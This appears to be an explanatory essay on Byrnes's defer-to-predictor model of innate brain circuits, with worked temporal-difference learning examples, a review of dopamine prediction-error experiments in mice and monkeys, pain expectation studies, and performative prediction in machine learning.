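Byrnes also points out that people can't salivate at will the way they can move a thumb. He takes this as mild support for the model, because it is what he would expect if a dedicated signal from the brainstem trained salivation separately from voluntary action.

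### When overrides are rare or one-sided

With a learning rate of 0.5, each step of override halves the error. An error of 0.8 falls to 0.05 after four steps, whether they happen within a second or over four years. Between overrides, an animal may act on the mistaken output thousands of times without getting any evidence against it.

In *All of TLW's Comments + Replies*, a page of one reader's exchanges with Byrnes and others, TLW considers a circuit that spends one second a week in override mode. It would receive outside information less than 0.0002% of the time (TLW's own figure is about ten times higher), so it would need a high learning rate to learn anything useful. Byrnes replied that the brain can also replay an important memory many times over the next day or during sleep, which would multiply the effect of each override.

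Overrides that only turn production on cause a different problem. Suppose food arrives one time in ten in some context. If innate circuitry sets production to 1 when food arrives and to 0 when it doesn't, the output averages 0.1. If the circuitry has no rule for turning production off, every override is a 1, and the output climbs towards 1. This correctly predicts the next override, but the body produces a full supply of enzymes for a meal that usually doesn't come. The absence of food is not an event in itself, so the model needs the rule that stops production after a long wait to give the predictor a signal to learn from.

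### Fear at the top of a ladder

An animal's behaviour can also prevent overrides. Byrnes illustrates the model with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a high-school student but wanted to join the stage crew for a play. His drama teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder, with nothing to hold on to, until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

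According to Byrnes, the predictor's output on the ladder was extreme fear, and the switch deferred to it, so Burns stayed afraid. His situation didn't change, so neither did the output. At 0.3 seconds per step, the predictor went 3,000 steps, or 15 minutes, without an error. Eventually innate circuitry in the brainstem, which limits how long the body stays in a state of alarm because it uses a lot of energy, overrode the fear and returned his heart rate and stress hormones to normal. The predictor was still outputting extreme fear, so it now had a large error and its output began to change.

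Byrnes supposes that Burns stayed up for at least 5 or 10 seconds after he became calm, which is about 17 to 33 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fear output that started at 0.9 would have fallen to about 0.15 after 17 steps and 0.03 after 33, so a single visit could be enough. Byrnes would be much less confident of a lasting cure if someone had magically removed Burns from the ladder a fraction of a second after the fear stopped.

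A person who never climbs a ladder never gets the override, so the fear becomes a self-confirming error. The effect of climbing down early is less clear. Under the model's rules, it should reduce the fear a little, because the person moves from a frightening context to a calmer one, whose lower output becomes the target.

The story fits the model well but doesn't prove the model right. Fear might fade after 15 uneventful minutes for many reasons, and one recollection isn't enough to tell them apart. In an earlier version, Byrnes described his explanation as speculation built on speculation.

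### Walking upstairs for a sweater

The same circuit can guide decisions if it predicts the signal Byrnes calls valence. Positive valence means a thought is good, all things considered, so the person keeps thinking it and acts on it. Negative valence makes the person drop the thought and turn to another.

Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater. Getting it means a 30-second walk upstairs, with no pleasure on the way. The predictor guesses a positive valence for this plan because the sweater has felt good before. The brainstem has no evidence of its own yet, so the switch defers to the predictor and the guess becomes the actual valence. The person stays motivated to keep walking. When they put the sweater on, its warmth and softness produce an override, which is also positive.

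Here the forecast is self-fulfilling in the strict sense, because it helps to cause the good outcome it predicts. If the guess had been negative, the person would have given up the idea and stayed cold. A wrongly negative guess would persist, as in the hot stove effect. But if the guess were wrongly positive, say because the sweater has become scratchy, it would soon lead to a negative override.

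An override can come from another predictor instead of straight from the outside world. In a comment, Byrnes confirmed that the reward signal in his model can depend on other predictors in defer-to-predictor mode, such as those for disgust or physiological arousal, but not on valence itself. Suppose someone has learned to feel disgusted by a harmless food. The disgust predictor's mistaken prediction produces real disgust, which can then act as an override for valence and teach the person that eating the food is a bad idea.

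### The next override or the sum of rewards

Whether the value predictor learns the next override or a total of later rewards depends on the switch. Let $m_{t+1}$ be 1 if the circuit is in override mode at the next step and 0 if it is deferring, and let $R_{t+1}$ be the level set by the override. The target is then

$$y_{t+1} = m_{t+1}\,R_{t+1} + (1 - m_{t+1})\,f(c_{t+1})$$

This is a special case of the TD(0) target. While the circuit defers, the reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1. An override acts as a final reward that ends the episode, and a new one begins immediately. If each context has its own table entry, Sutton's 1988 theorem applies under its usual conditions, including that an override must eventually come. The expected output for each context then converges to the average next override from that context. The theorem also assumes that the outputs don't influence what happens next, which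 is often false in this model.

Textbook TD learning would add the two signals instead of switching between them, so without discounting the target would be $R_{t+1} + f(c_{t+1})$. The two versions can give very different values. The table uses invented rewards and no discounting.

| What happens | Value with a switch | Value with a sum |
|---|---|---|
| A game ends in a win worth 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second for 20 seconds | −1 | −20 |
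| A stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second for 40 seconds | −1 | −40 |
| A sweet worth 1 leads to an injury worth −10 the next day | 1 | −9 |

The versions agree on the game because there is only one reward. In Byrnes's example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that reward was +1 or −1 at the end. But the earlier moves have to count as "no override", not as an override of 0. If they overrode the output to 0, the predictor would learn a value of 0 for almost every position, even in games it was certain to win.

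Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to a switch. He doesn't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, and he relates this to the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. This is weak evidence at best, because what people remember about pain may differ from the values that guide their choices. A sum could also produce the same result if the reward could depend on the prediction. For example, if the reward at an override is set to $R_{t+1} - f(c_{t+1})$, the sum equals $R_{t+1}$, the same value the switch gives.

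There are also possibilities in between. Suppose the circuit always blends the two sources, giving the outside signal a weight of 0.1 and the prediction a weight of 0.9. The predictor then learns

$$0.1\,(R_{t+1} + 0.9\,R_{t+2} + 0.81\,R_{t+3} + \cdots)$$

which is one tenth of the ordinary return with $\gamma$ at 0.9. A fixed blend of this kind would therefore rank plans exactly as a textbook critic does.

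The last row of the table seems to be a serious problem for the switch, because the injury comes after the next override. Byrnes uses a similar example, in which eating a jelly bean now means that a monster will bite off the person's arm tomorrow. He answers that the person wouldn't eat it, because thinking about tomorrow makes the whole plan seem bad. This answer works if they already know about the monster and have learned to value injuries negatively. But it leaves the long-range planning to whatever part of the brain connects the jelly bean with the monster. A critic that learns sums could learn from experience that jelly beans lead to trouble, even if no one had explained why.

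### Why predict before the last moment?

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes reports that he added an introduction to the model because many readers had struggled to follow it. Eli Tyre, one of the readers whose questions prompted the change, asked why the circuit would predict a meal minutes in advance when the predictor only looks 0.3 seconds ahead. Suppose a clear clue always appears shortly before an override. The predictor could output random values until the clue and then switch to the right one, so why would the early outputs become accurate?

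According to Byrnes, when the context is constant, the early and late outputs come from the same calculation. If the context four minutes before an override is identical to the context 0.3 seconds before it, the predictor must give the same output both times, so an override that corrects one output also corrects the other.

When the context changes, the jump at the clue is an error, because the output after the clue is the target for the output just before it. With enough repetitions, the correction spreads back to all the earlier outputs and the jump disappears. If half the clues lead to an override of 1 and the rest to an override of 0, the output before the clue settles around 0.5. The output still jumps when the clue appears, but the upward and downward jumps balance.

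Tyre had also wondered whether the circuit's look-ahead might grow by 0.3 seconds with each repetition. Byrnes confirmed that this happens in ordinary TD learning, as it did in the three-state chain, but doubted that it is common in animals, which usually seem to learn from far fewer repetitions than this would require.

### Ideas that last from the plan to the reward

The 30-second walk for the sweater takes 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds. If every step had a separate context, the person would have to make the trip about 100 times before its pleasure affected the first step. Byrnes notes that, by the same reasoning, planning a holiday a month ahead would require about ten million earlier holidays.

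He solves this by using a part of the context that lasts. The idea "I'm going to put on my sweater" is active at the bottom of the stairs and still active when the sweater goes on. Suppose the predictor's output is the sum of a weight for this idea and a weight for the person's location, with all weights starting at 0. An override of 1 arrives in the bedroom, and the update raises the weight for the idea to 0.4. The output at the bottom of the stairs immediately rises to 0.4 too, because the same idea is active there, so one trip does what would otherwise have taken 100.

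This is function approximation, with the benefits and risks described earlier for shared parameters. If the sweater is in the wash, the idea has the same weight and the person sets off just as willingly, until they notice. The shortcut also works only if the learner already has a suitable lasting idea, which in the model must come from a separate learning process in the cortex. Eligibility traces and multi-step targets also carry information back over many steps, but without requiring an idea that spans the whole period.

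A further difficulty is that people's thoughts often change for reasons unrelated to the plan. In an example from Byrnes, someone doing maths homework considers taking the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. If the square root had a value of 0.5 and the appointment has a value of −0.5, an ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the square root's value to 0, even though the alarm is irrelevant to the algebra. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when an interruption occurs. This would also let people put a plan aside and return to it later without changing its value. The toy model doesn't include this feature.

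### When the output affects the next override

Another reader objected to the claim that the predictor learns the next override, because in the enzyme example the output affects which override comes next. An hour after a meal, the output should be low. A low output won't cause the innate circuitry to stop production, so the next override will probably come at dinner and turn production up. The low output is therefore a wrong forecast of the next override, even though it is what digestion needs.

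Byrnes replied that the claim describes the point where learning stops. In his example, production ranges from 0 to 10, overrides are always 0 or 10, and the context never changes.

| Predictor's output | Overrides to 0 | Overrides to 10 | Average override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 1.8 | 85% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 83% | 17% | 1.7 |

When the output is 2, the average override is lower than the output, so learning reduces the output. The lower output makes overrides to 0 less frequent, which raises the average. When the output reaches 1.7, it equals the average override, and learning stops. Byrnes compares this to a sentence that is true only if a forecaster gives it less than a 50% chance of being true. A forecaster who keeps adjusting the estimate ends up at 50%.

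The forecast is now correct, but the output helped determine the overrides that make it correct. The output also works against what it predicts, because producing more enzymes makes an override to 10 less likely. Byrnes gives the example of a blindfolded driver on a go-kart track who steers right when expecting to hit the left side. Better steering makes the expected collision happen less often.

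The reply depends on both kinds of override continuing. If an output of 1.7 never led the innate circuitry to stop production, every override would be a 10, and learning would raise the output until some overrides to 0 occurred. The circuit therefore settles where corrections in the two directions balance, which is not necessarily the best level for digestion. The reader suggested that it might be better to think of the circuit as a control system, like a thermostat, than as a predictor. Byrnes kept the word "prediction" but agreed that it can give the false impression that the circuit passively forecasts an independent event.

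### Oscillations with no error

While the switch defers, an output that repeats can have zero error, just as a steady one can. TLW pointed out that if the predictor looks 300 milliseconds ahead, any output that repeats every 300 milliseconds, such as a sine wave, always equals its own target. Byrnes agreed that such an output would have zero error.

But he doubted that it would arise. His predictor computes its output from the context and its adjustable parameters, so if neither changes, the output can't change. The parameters would have to oscillate, and he expected them to change too slowly for that. TLW answered that a real neuron can fire rhythmically even when its input is constant. Byrnes's argument therefore holds for a predictor without internal rhythm or memory of its recent activity, but a network of real neurons may have both.

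Overrides don't necessarily eliminate an oscillation. TLW described a deliberately contrived case with a 900-millisecond cycle. One override sets the output to 1 for the first 150 milliseconds, and another sets it to 0 between 450 and 600 milliseconds. The circuit defers the rest of the time. The best constant output is 0.5, which is wrong during every override. But an output that alternates between 1 and 0 every 150 milliseconds matches both overrides and its own value 300 milliseconds later, so it has no error. Byrnes accepted this too, but replied that zero error in the predictor doesn't mean that the whole system works well. He added that rapid oscillations would be bad for an animal and that people don't notice their goosebumps coming and going several times a second.

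TLW also raised a concern about stability. If the predictor exaggerates each change it predicts, the feedback loop can amplify small fluctuations into large ones, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. TLW suggested that epileptic seizures might be an example. Byrnes thought this unlikely to be a general explanation, because seizures have many causes and can start in brain areas that he doesn't think make this kind of prediction.

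Slow learning would reduce the danger. Byrnes reasoned that a learner with a thousandth of the learning rate and a thousand times as many repetitions would end up with about the same trained predictor, which could still respond quickly. TLW objected that people learn from far fewer repetitions than that, and that a single session on a ladder apparently changed Burns's fear for good. Byrnes answered that even a few seconds of calm are long compared with the circuit's look-ahead, so the parameters could change gradually and still change a lot in one session.

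TLW asked for an example of a learner that could represent most functions yet never change its output too much after a single correction. TLW knew of none, and the exchange didn't produce one. Simulating the circuit with a predictor that has its own memory would show whether oscillations appear at learning rates high enough to explain the ladder.

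## Whether dopamine signals follow temporal-difference learning

Byrnes worked out his circuit by reasoning, but neuroscientists have been testing a related idea in animals since the 1990s. They want to know whether the brain chemical dopamine carries a TD error. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the striatum, a region that helps animals learn which cues and actions lead to reward. If dopamine there rises and falls with the TD error, it could train the brain's predictions of reward the way the TD error trains a critic.

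### The 1997 finding

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the case in 1997 with recordings from macaque monkeys, which *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* summarises. When juice arrived unexpectedly, dopamine neurons fired faster. Once a monkey had learned that a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons fired faster at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the cue came but the juice didn't, they fired more slowly than normal. (The normal rate is about 4 to 5 spikes a second, according to *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*.)

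Each dopamine response matches a TD error. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and a trained monkey values the time after the cue at 1 and the time before it at 0.

| Event | Reward + next value − current value | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Cue | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to come | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

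The burst at the cue persists because the monkey can't predict when the cue will come, so the value just before the cue stays low. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a later experiment with several rewards in sequence, the size of monkey dopamine neurons' responses also matched the TD error.

However, results from trained animals can't show how the animals learned. A one-step TD learner and a Monte Carlo learner would differ only during learning. Both would end up valuing the cue at 1, and TD errors calculated from their predictions would then be identical.

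### A response that moves backwards

Suppose a cue puts an animal in state A of the three-state chain, which leads through B and C to a reward of 1. The step size is again 0.5, and the value before the cue stays at 0. The table shows the TD errors during each trial, calculated from each kind of learner's predictions.

| Trial | Learner | At the cue | A to B | B to C | At the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
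| 1 | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | One-step TD | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Monte Carlo | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6 | One-step TD | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 6 | Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

With one-step TD, the prediction error moves gradually back through the delay from the reward to the cue. With Monte Carlo, it shrinks at the reward and grows at the cue without appearing in between, because all three predictions rise together. A dopamine response that moved gradually backwards would therefore suggest that animals learn earlier predictions from later ones. The absence of a gradual shift would be weaker evidence against TD learning, because TD(λ) with a high λ also corrects all the predictions almost at once.

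Researchers had looked for the shift without finding it until *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020) reported it in mice. Seven untrained mice smelled an odour for one second and usually received water two seconds after it ended. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the lower part of the striatum. Early in training, dopamine rose late in the delay before the water. With practice, the peak came earlier in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average, or one second every 250 trials.

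The shift was faster in experienced mice that had to learn that a familiar odour now meant water. Licking couldn't explain the shift, because the mice licked most about 0.9 seconds after the dopamine peak, and the timing of their licks didn't shift consistently. The published version of the study, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (2022), reports the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release.

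Amo and colleagues suggest that their slow sensor made the shift easier to see by adding up small signals over time. In their simulations, a slow sensor enlarged the moving bump of a TD(λ) learner but didn't create one for a Monte Carlo learner. This is good evidence that bootstrapping can occur, though not that animals always learn this way. Eligibility traces would make the response appear directly at the cue, and it did so in an earlier experiment on rats with one second between cue and reward, as Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) point out in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*.

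Other findings don't fit the simple chain. In mice, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) found that the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow. In the chain, the errors in each trial always add up to 1, so any drop in the error at the reward must be matched by a rise earlier in the trial. The missing error could have been spread too thinly over the delay to detect.

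The chain also assumes that the brain has a separate state for each moment between cue and reward, even when nothing outside it changes. But *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (2024) argues that neurons generally start firing in sequence across such a delay only after the animal has learned the association, whereas a TD learner would need those sequences from the start.

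### Ramps on the way to a reward

Dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. This seems to contradict the TD account, because a fully predicted approach should produce no prediction error. The rise looks more like value itself, which increases as a discounted reward gets nearer.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, tested whether dopamine signals value or a TD error by changing how mice moved through a virtual scene, including by teleporting them towards the reward. After a teleport, a value signal should jump to a higher level and stay there, whereas a TD error signal should spike briefly, because value rises suddenly only once. The dopamine responses fitted the TD error explanation.

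Mikhael and colleagues address the separate problem of why an error would remain after training. They argue that an animal that keeps using what it sees to correct its estimate of its position will produce dopamine ramps even if its learning is unbiased. Their theory also implied that dopamine should sometimes rise and then fall before the reward, and they observed this in mice.

The ramps don't settle whether dopamine signals follow TD learning. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found that rats running through a maze showed ramps in proportion to the value of each location. After a reward, these values spread back along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning, but they also changed elsewhere in the maze, as if the rat had worked out the consequences from a mental map. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental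 timescales* (2025) found that mice in a virtual hallway showed ramps only when the gaps between trials were short, although they ran towards the reward just as fast when the gaps were long.

### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes the most developed alternative, a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). In this model, when something important happens, the animal looks back in memory for what came before it, rather than predicting forward from a cue. If a cue precedes reward more often than expected by chance, the animal treats it as a possible cause. Dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

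Looking back and looking forward can give very different numbers. Suppose an animal meets a cue 100 times and receives 10 rewards, all of them after the cue. The chance that a reward follows the cue is 10%, but the chance that the cue preceded a reward is 100%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{reward follows cue}) = P(\text{cue preceded reward}) \times \frac{\text{number of rewards}}{\text{number of cues}}$$

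In this example, the forward prediction is $1 \times 10/100 = 0.1$. The animal can therefore store the backward association and calculate the forward prediction when it needs it.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice, chosen so that the two theories would predict different results. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors was strongest. Four of the tests were:

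| Change to the task | Expected from TD errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to the experiment receive sugar water at random times | The response to sugar falls slightly | It rose in every mouse |
| The delay from cue to reward grows permanently from 3 to 9 seconds | The cue response falls | No significant change |
| The reward stops coming | The cue response vanishes along with licking | It remained well after licking stopped |
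| A second cue sometimes comes before the first cue's reward | Dopamine dips at the second cue | It rose, but less than usual |

The first result is especially hard for the TD account to explain. Under TD, an unpredicted reward should produce the largest error at the beginning, when the animal expects nothing. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn to like sugar.

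Another test is directly relevant to bootstrapping. Mice heard one cue, then a second, and then received a reward. In a one-step learner, the first cue can gain value only through the second. Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine in the period from the second cue until the reward, which completely prevented learning in their TD simulations. Every mouse still learned and developed a dopamine response to the first cue. Jeong and colleagues also saw no dopamine response moving backwards through the delay, whereas Amo and colleagues did.

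These tests count strongly against TD learning with the usual division of a trial into states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some other division might fit their data. They regard this freedom as a weakness, because a theory is very hard to refute if researchers can choose its states after seeing the results.

### The reply on contingency

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) responded with an experiment on 30 mice, reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Odour A was followed by water on 75% of its trials. Some mice then began to receive extra water without warning, while others received the same amount of extra water, signalled by a different odour.

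In both groups, water still followed odour A 75% of the time, and half of all rewards came after odour A, so a simple backward measure can't distinguish the groups. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less at odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, while the other group's fell much less.

The TD error explains this because it subtracts the value of waiting just before the odour from the discounted value after it. Without discounting, if waiting is worth nothing and the odour is worth 0.75, the error is 0.75. If surprise water raises the value of waiting to an illustrative 0.3, the error falls to 0.45, although odour A is as reliable as before. When another odour announces the extra water, TD learning can attribute most of its value to that odour.

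This works only if the model represents the time between trials suitably. A model that leaves out that time predicts no change in either group, and a model in which mice time every trial perfectly predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues partly answered the objection that the states are chosen to fit the data. They used TD learning to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward in time, and the networks developed states similar to those in their best hand-built model.

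Earlier work on rats had shown that such effects can be specific to one cue. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) paired two cues with two different foods, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats became less inclined to approach in response to the cue for that food, but not in response to the other cue. A single value for the whole situation wouldn't explain this, because the extra food would then have reduced the response to both cues.

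### A circuit that subtracts

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) tested the proposed mechanism directly in experiments on a total of 74 mice. They used light to activate D1 neurons, cells in the striatum whose activity resembles a prediction of value, and measured how dopamine neurons responded.

When the D1 neurons started firing, dopamine rose. While they fired steadily, dopamine settled below its normal level, and when they stopped, it dipped further. A TD error would do the same if the D1 signal were the value $V$. The error is positive when $V$ rises and negative when it falls, and if $V$ is constant with no reward, it is

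$$\gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

which is slightly negative. From the size of this effect, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward three seconds away would be worth about 15% of its full value. An earlier study had found 0.56, but another had found about 0.9.

They also showed that the signal matters for natural rewards. When they silenced part of the nucleus accumbens, dopamine responded much more to water that an odour had predicted, and less to the odour. The response to unpredicted water didn't change. This is what should happen if the subtracted prediction is missing.

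In a further experiment, they replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. The mice gradually developed a dopamine response to the odour and a dip in dopamine when the expected stimulation didn't come, but both were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The experiments provide strong evidence that the circuit can calculate a TD error, but they don't show how much of an animal's ordinary learning depends on it.

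### Learning speed and erased memories

Supporters of the backward-looking model have since found two results that ordinary TD learning doesn't explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice took 94 trials to learn with the short gaps and 8.8 with the long ones. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively.

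Learning therefore took about an hour and a half in both groups, even though one had a tenth as many trials. A TD learner with a fixed step size would instead need about the same number of trials in both. The step size could be made proportional to the time between rewards, but TD theory gives no reason to do so. That proportional rule does follow from the backward-looking model, in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it.

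*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) used the model to predict when an animal would truly forget. Mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. One group then heard the first tone repeatedly without reward until they stopped licking. When the rewards returned, these mice relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. A second group also heard the first tone without reward, but the second tone continued to bring sugar. These mice relearned as slowly as they had originally learned, and 40% of them never relearned.

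According to the model, an animal revises its memory of what precedes reward only when it receives a reward. The second group kept receiving rewards that the first tone hadn't preceded, so it lost the association. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the memory survived. Rewards given more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone also erased the memory. This is hard to explain if the animal decides whether to keep the old memory while it is learning that the tone no longer predicts reward. One theory that assumes this matched the results from the first two groups, but not the later results.

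### More than one prediction error

Another possibility is that different dopamine neurons carry different errors. In a model that Lee and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron receives information about only some features of the situation, such as what the animal sees, and calculates its error from those. In a simplified version, total value is a sum of parts, $V = V_1 + V_2 + \cdots + V_n$, and neuron $i$ signals

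$$\delta_i = \frac{R}{n} + \gamma V_i' - V_i$$

where $V_i'$ is its part of the next value. The individual errors add up to the ordinary TD error, but a single neuron may respond to a picture or a movement that barely changes total value. Recordings that look inconsistent with TD learning neuron by neuron could then still be consistent with it overall.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found that visual responses in one group of dopamine neurons fit this model, but the responses could also have come from a different visual pathway. In another part of the striatum, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) found errors that were based only on the stimulus and left out other information the animal could use to predict reward.

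Some dopamine signals track more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before either cue was linked to reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that dopamine neurons fired more when a reward had an unexpected flavour, as well as when it was larger than expected. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) artificially triggered dopamine in rats. The rats learned which events went together, but the cues before the dopamine burst didn't gain value of their own. These results fit a general signal for learning predictions better than a signal for reward alone.

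Researchers still disagree about how much of the original theory to keep. In Exame's *Novas descobertas desafiam 'teoria do prazer' no cérebro* (2026), the neuroscientist David Redish says the new data show more complexity but don't completely invalidate the model. His colleague Josh Dudman favours exploring new approaches. In Infobae's *Dopamina bajo la lupa* (2026), Kauê Costa, who led the experiment on neutral cues, calls the framework insufficient but adds that anyone who challenges it needs to be sure of their case.

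The evidence that dopamine signals often resemble TD errors is strong, and the work on D1 neurons suggests how the brain could calculate these errors. The evidence that animals learn earlier predictions from later ones is weaker because it rests mainly on the backward shift, which Jeong and colleagues didn't find.

### Expectations that change what they predict

In most of these experiments, a prediction can't make itself true, because the mice receive water whether or not they lick beforehand. When Qian and colleagues stopped all the rewards, the mice licked less and less in response to the odour over three sessions. If a circuit like Byrnes's controls licking, it must receive an override when water doesn't come.

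Pain is a better place to look for self-fulfilling predictions, because expecting pain can change how it feels. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes an experiment in which people learned to associate abstract shapes with pictures of high or low temperatures. They then saw the shapes before real heat was applied to their arm or leg, and rated how much pain they expected and how much they felt. The heat was equally intense after every shape, but expectations and pain reinforced each other.

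Other experiments have found similar effects. In *Opposing Effects of Expectancy and Somatic Focus on Pain*, people rated moderate stimulation as more painful after a cue for high pain than after a cue for low pain. *Negative expectations interfere with the analgesic effect of safety cues on pain perception* found that expectations could raise or lower the ratings of moderate stimuli.

A simple model shows how such a loop would affect learning. Let $h$ be the pain that the heat would cause without any expectation, $e$ the expected pain, and $k$ the weight of the expectation in what the person feels. The pain they feel is $(1-k)h + ke$. If they then adjust their expectation towards it with a learning rate of $\alpha$, the update is

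$$e \leftarrow e + \alpha(1-k)(h - e)$$

Suppose someone expects a pain of 70 from heat that would otherwise cause 50, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If expectation has no influence on the pain, they expect about 52 after ten trials. If $k$ is 0.5, they still expect about 57. The error shrinks more slowly because their expectation raises the pain they feel, and they learn from that pain. The error eventually shrinks unless $k$ is 1, which corresponds to Byrnes's circuit while it defers to its predictor.

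The pain experiments therefore suggest that predictions of pain partly fulfil themselves, but they don't show that the brain copies a prediction completely. People's ratings could also reflect how much pain they think they ought to feel, although the experiment with the shapes also included brain scans. Evidence from patients is harder to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Patient Expectations in Individualised Anaesthesia and Analgesia* (2026) reports that people who expect more pain after surgery tend to have more, but some of them may have good reason to expect it.

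A stricter test of Byrnes's circuit would use a response such as salivation. An experimenter could activate the brainstem signal for salivation after a neutral sound, without giving food, until the sound alone made the animal salivate. The experimenter would then keep playing the sound without activating the signal. The response should fade from the first trials if the predictor's target is the arrival of food, but last until the brainstem intervenes if the target is the predictor's own output.

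## Supervised predictors that influence what they predict

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default. It charges more interest to the applicants the model rates as risky, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. The model's forecasts therefore help cause the defaults they predict, even though the bank used ordinary supervised learning with real outcomes as labels. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the general problem that the choice of predictor can change the data later used to evaluate it.

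In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves, because people would react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered this in 1954 by showing that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome, between 0 and 1, that follows when a forecaster publishes $p$. Since $R(0)$ can't be below 0 and $R(1)$ can't be above 1, the difference $R(p) - p$ is at least 0 when $p = 0$ and at most 0 when $p = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some $p$ in between or at either end, and that forecast comes true when published.

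There may be several such points. For example, a forecast that 10% of a group will default on their loans might bring a low interest rate, at which 10% do default, while a forecast of 30% might bring a high rate, at which 30% of the same group default. Both forecasts would be correct, as were the forecasts of 2 and 10 for the room with two levers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

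Supervised predictors can also cause self-confirming errors. If a bank refuses an applicant it wrongly considers risky, it never finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

### Stable forecasts and best forecasts

Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that arise when a predictor with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and let $L(\theta, D)$ be its average loss on data $D$. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

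$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A stable predictor has the lowest loss of any predictor on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. The best predictor has the lowest loss when we test each predictor on the data that its own use would produce.

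They show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$, either 1 or −1, affects the chance of heads, and so does the forecast:

$$\text{forecast} = \tfrac12 + \theta x, \qquad \text{actual chance} = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's own effect and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable predictor has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the best one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the results for $x = 1$, with $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both equal to 0.2.

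| Predictor | $\theta$ | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Best | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

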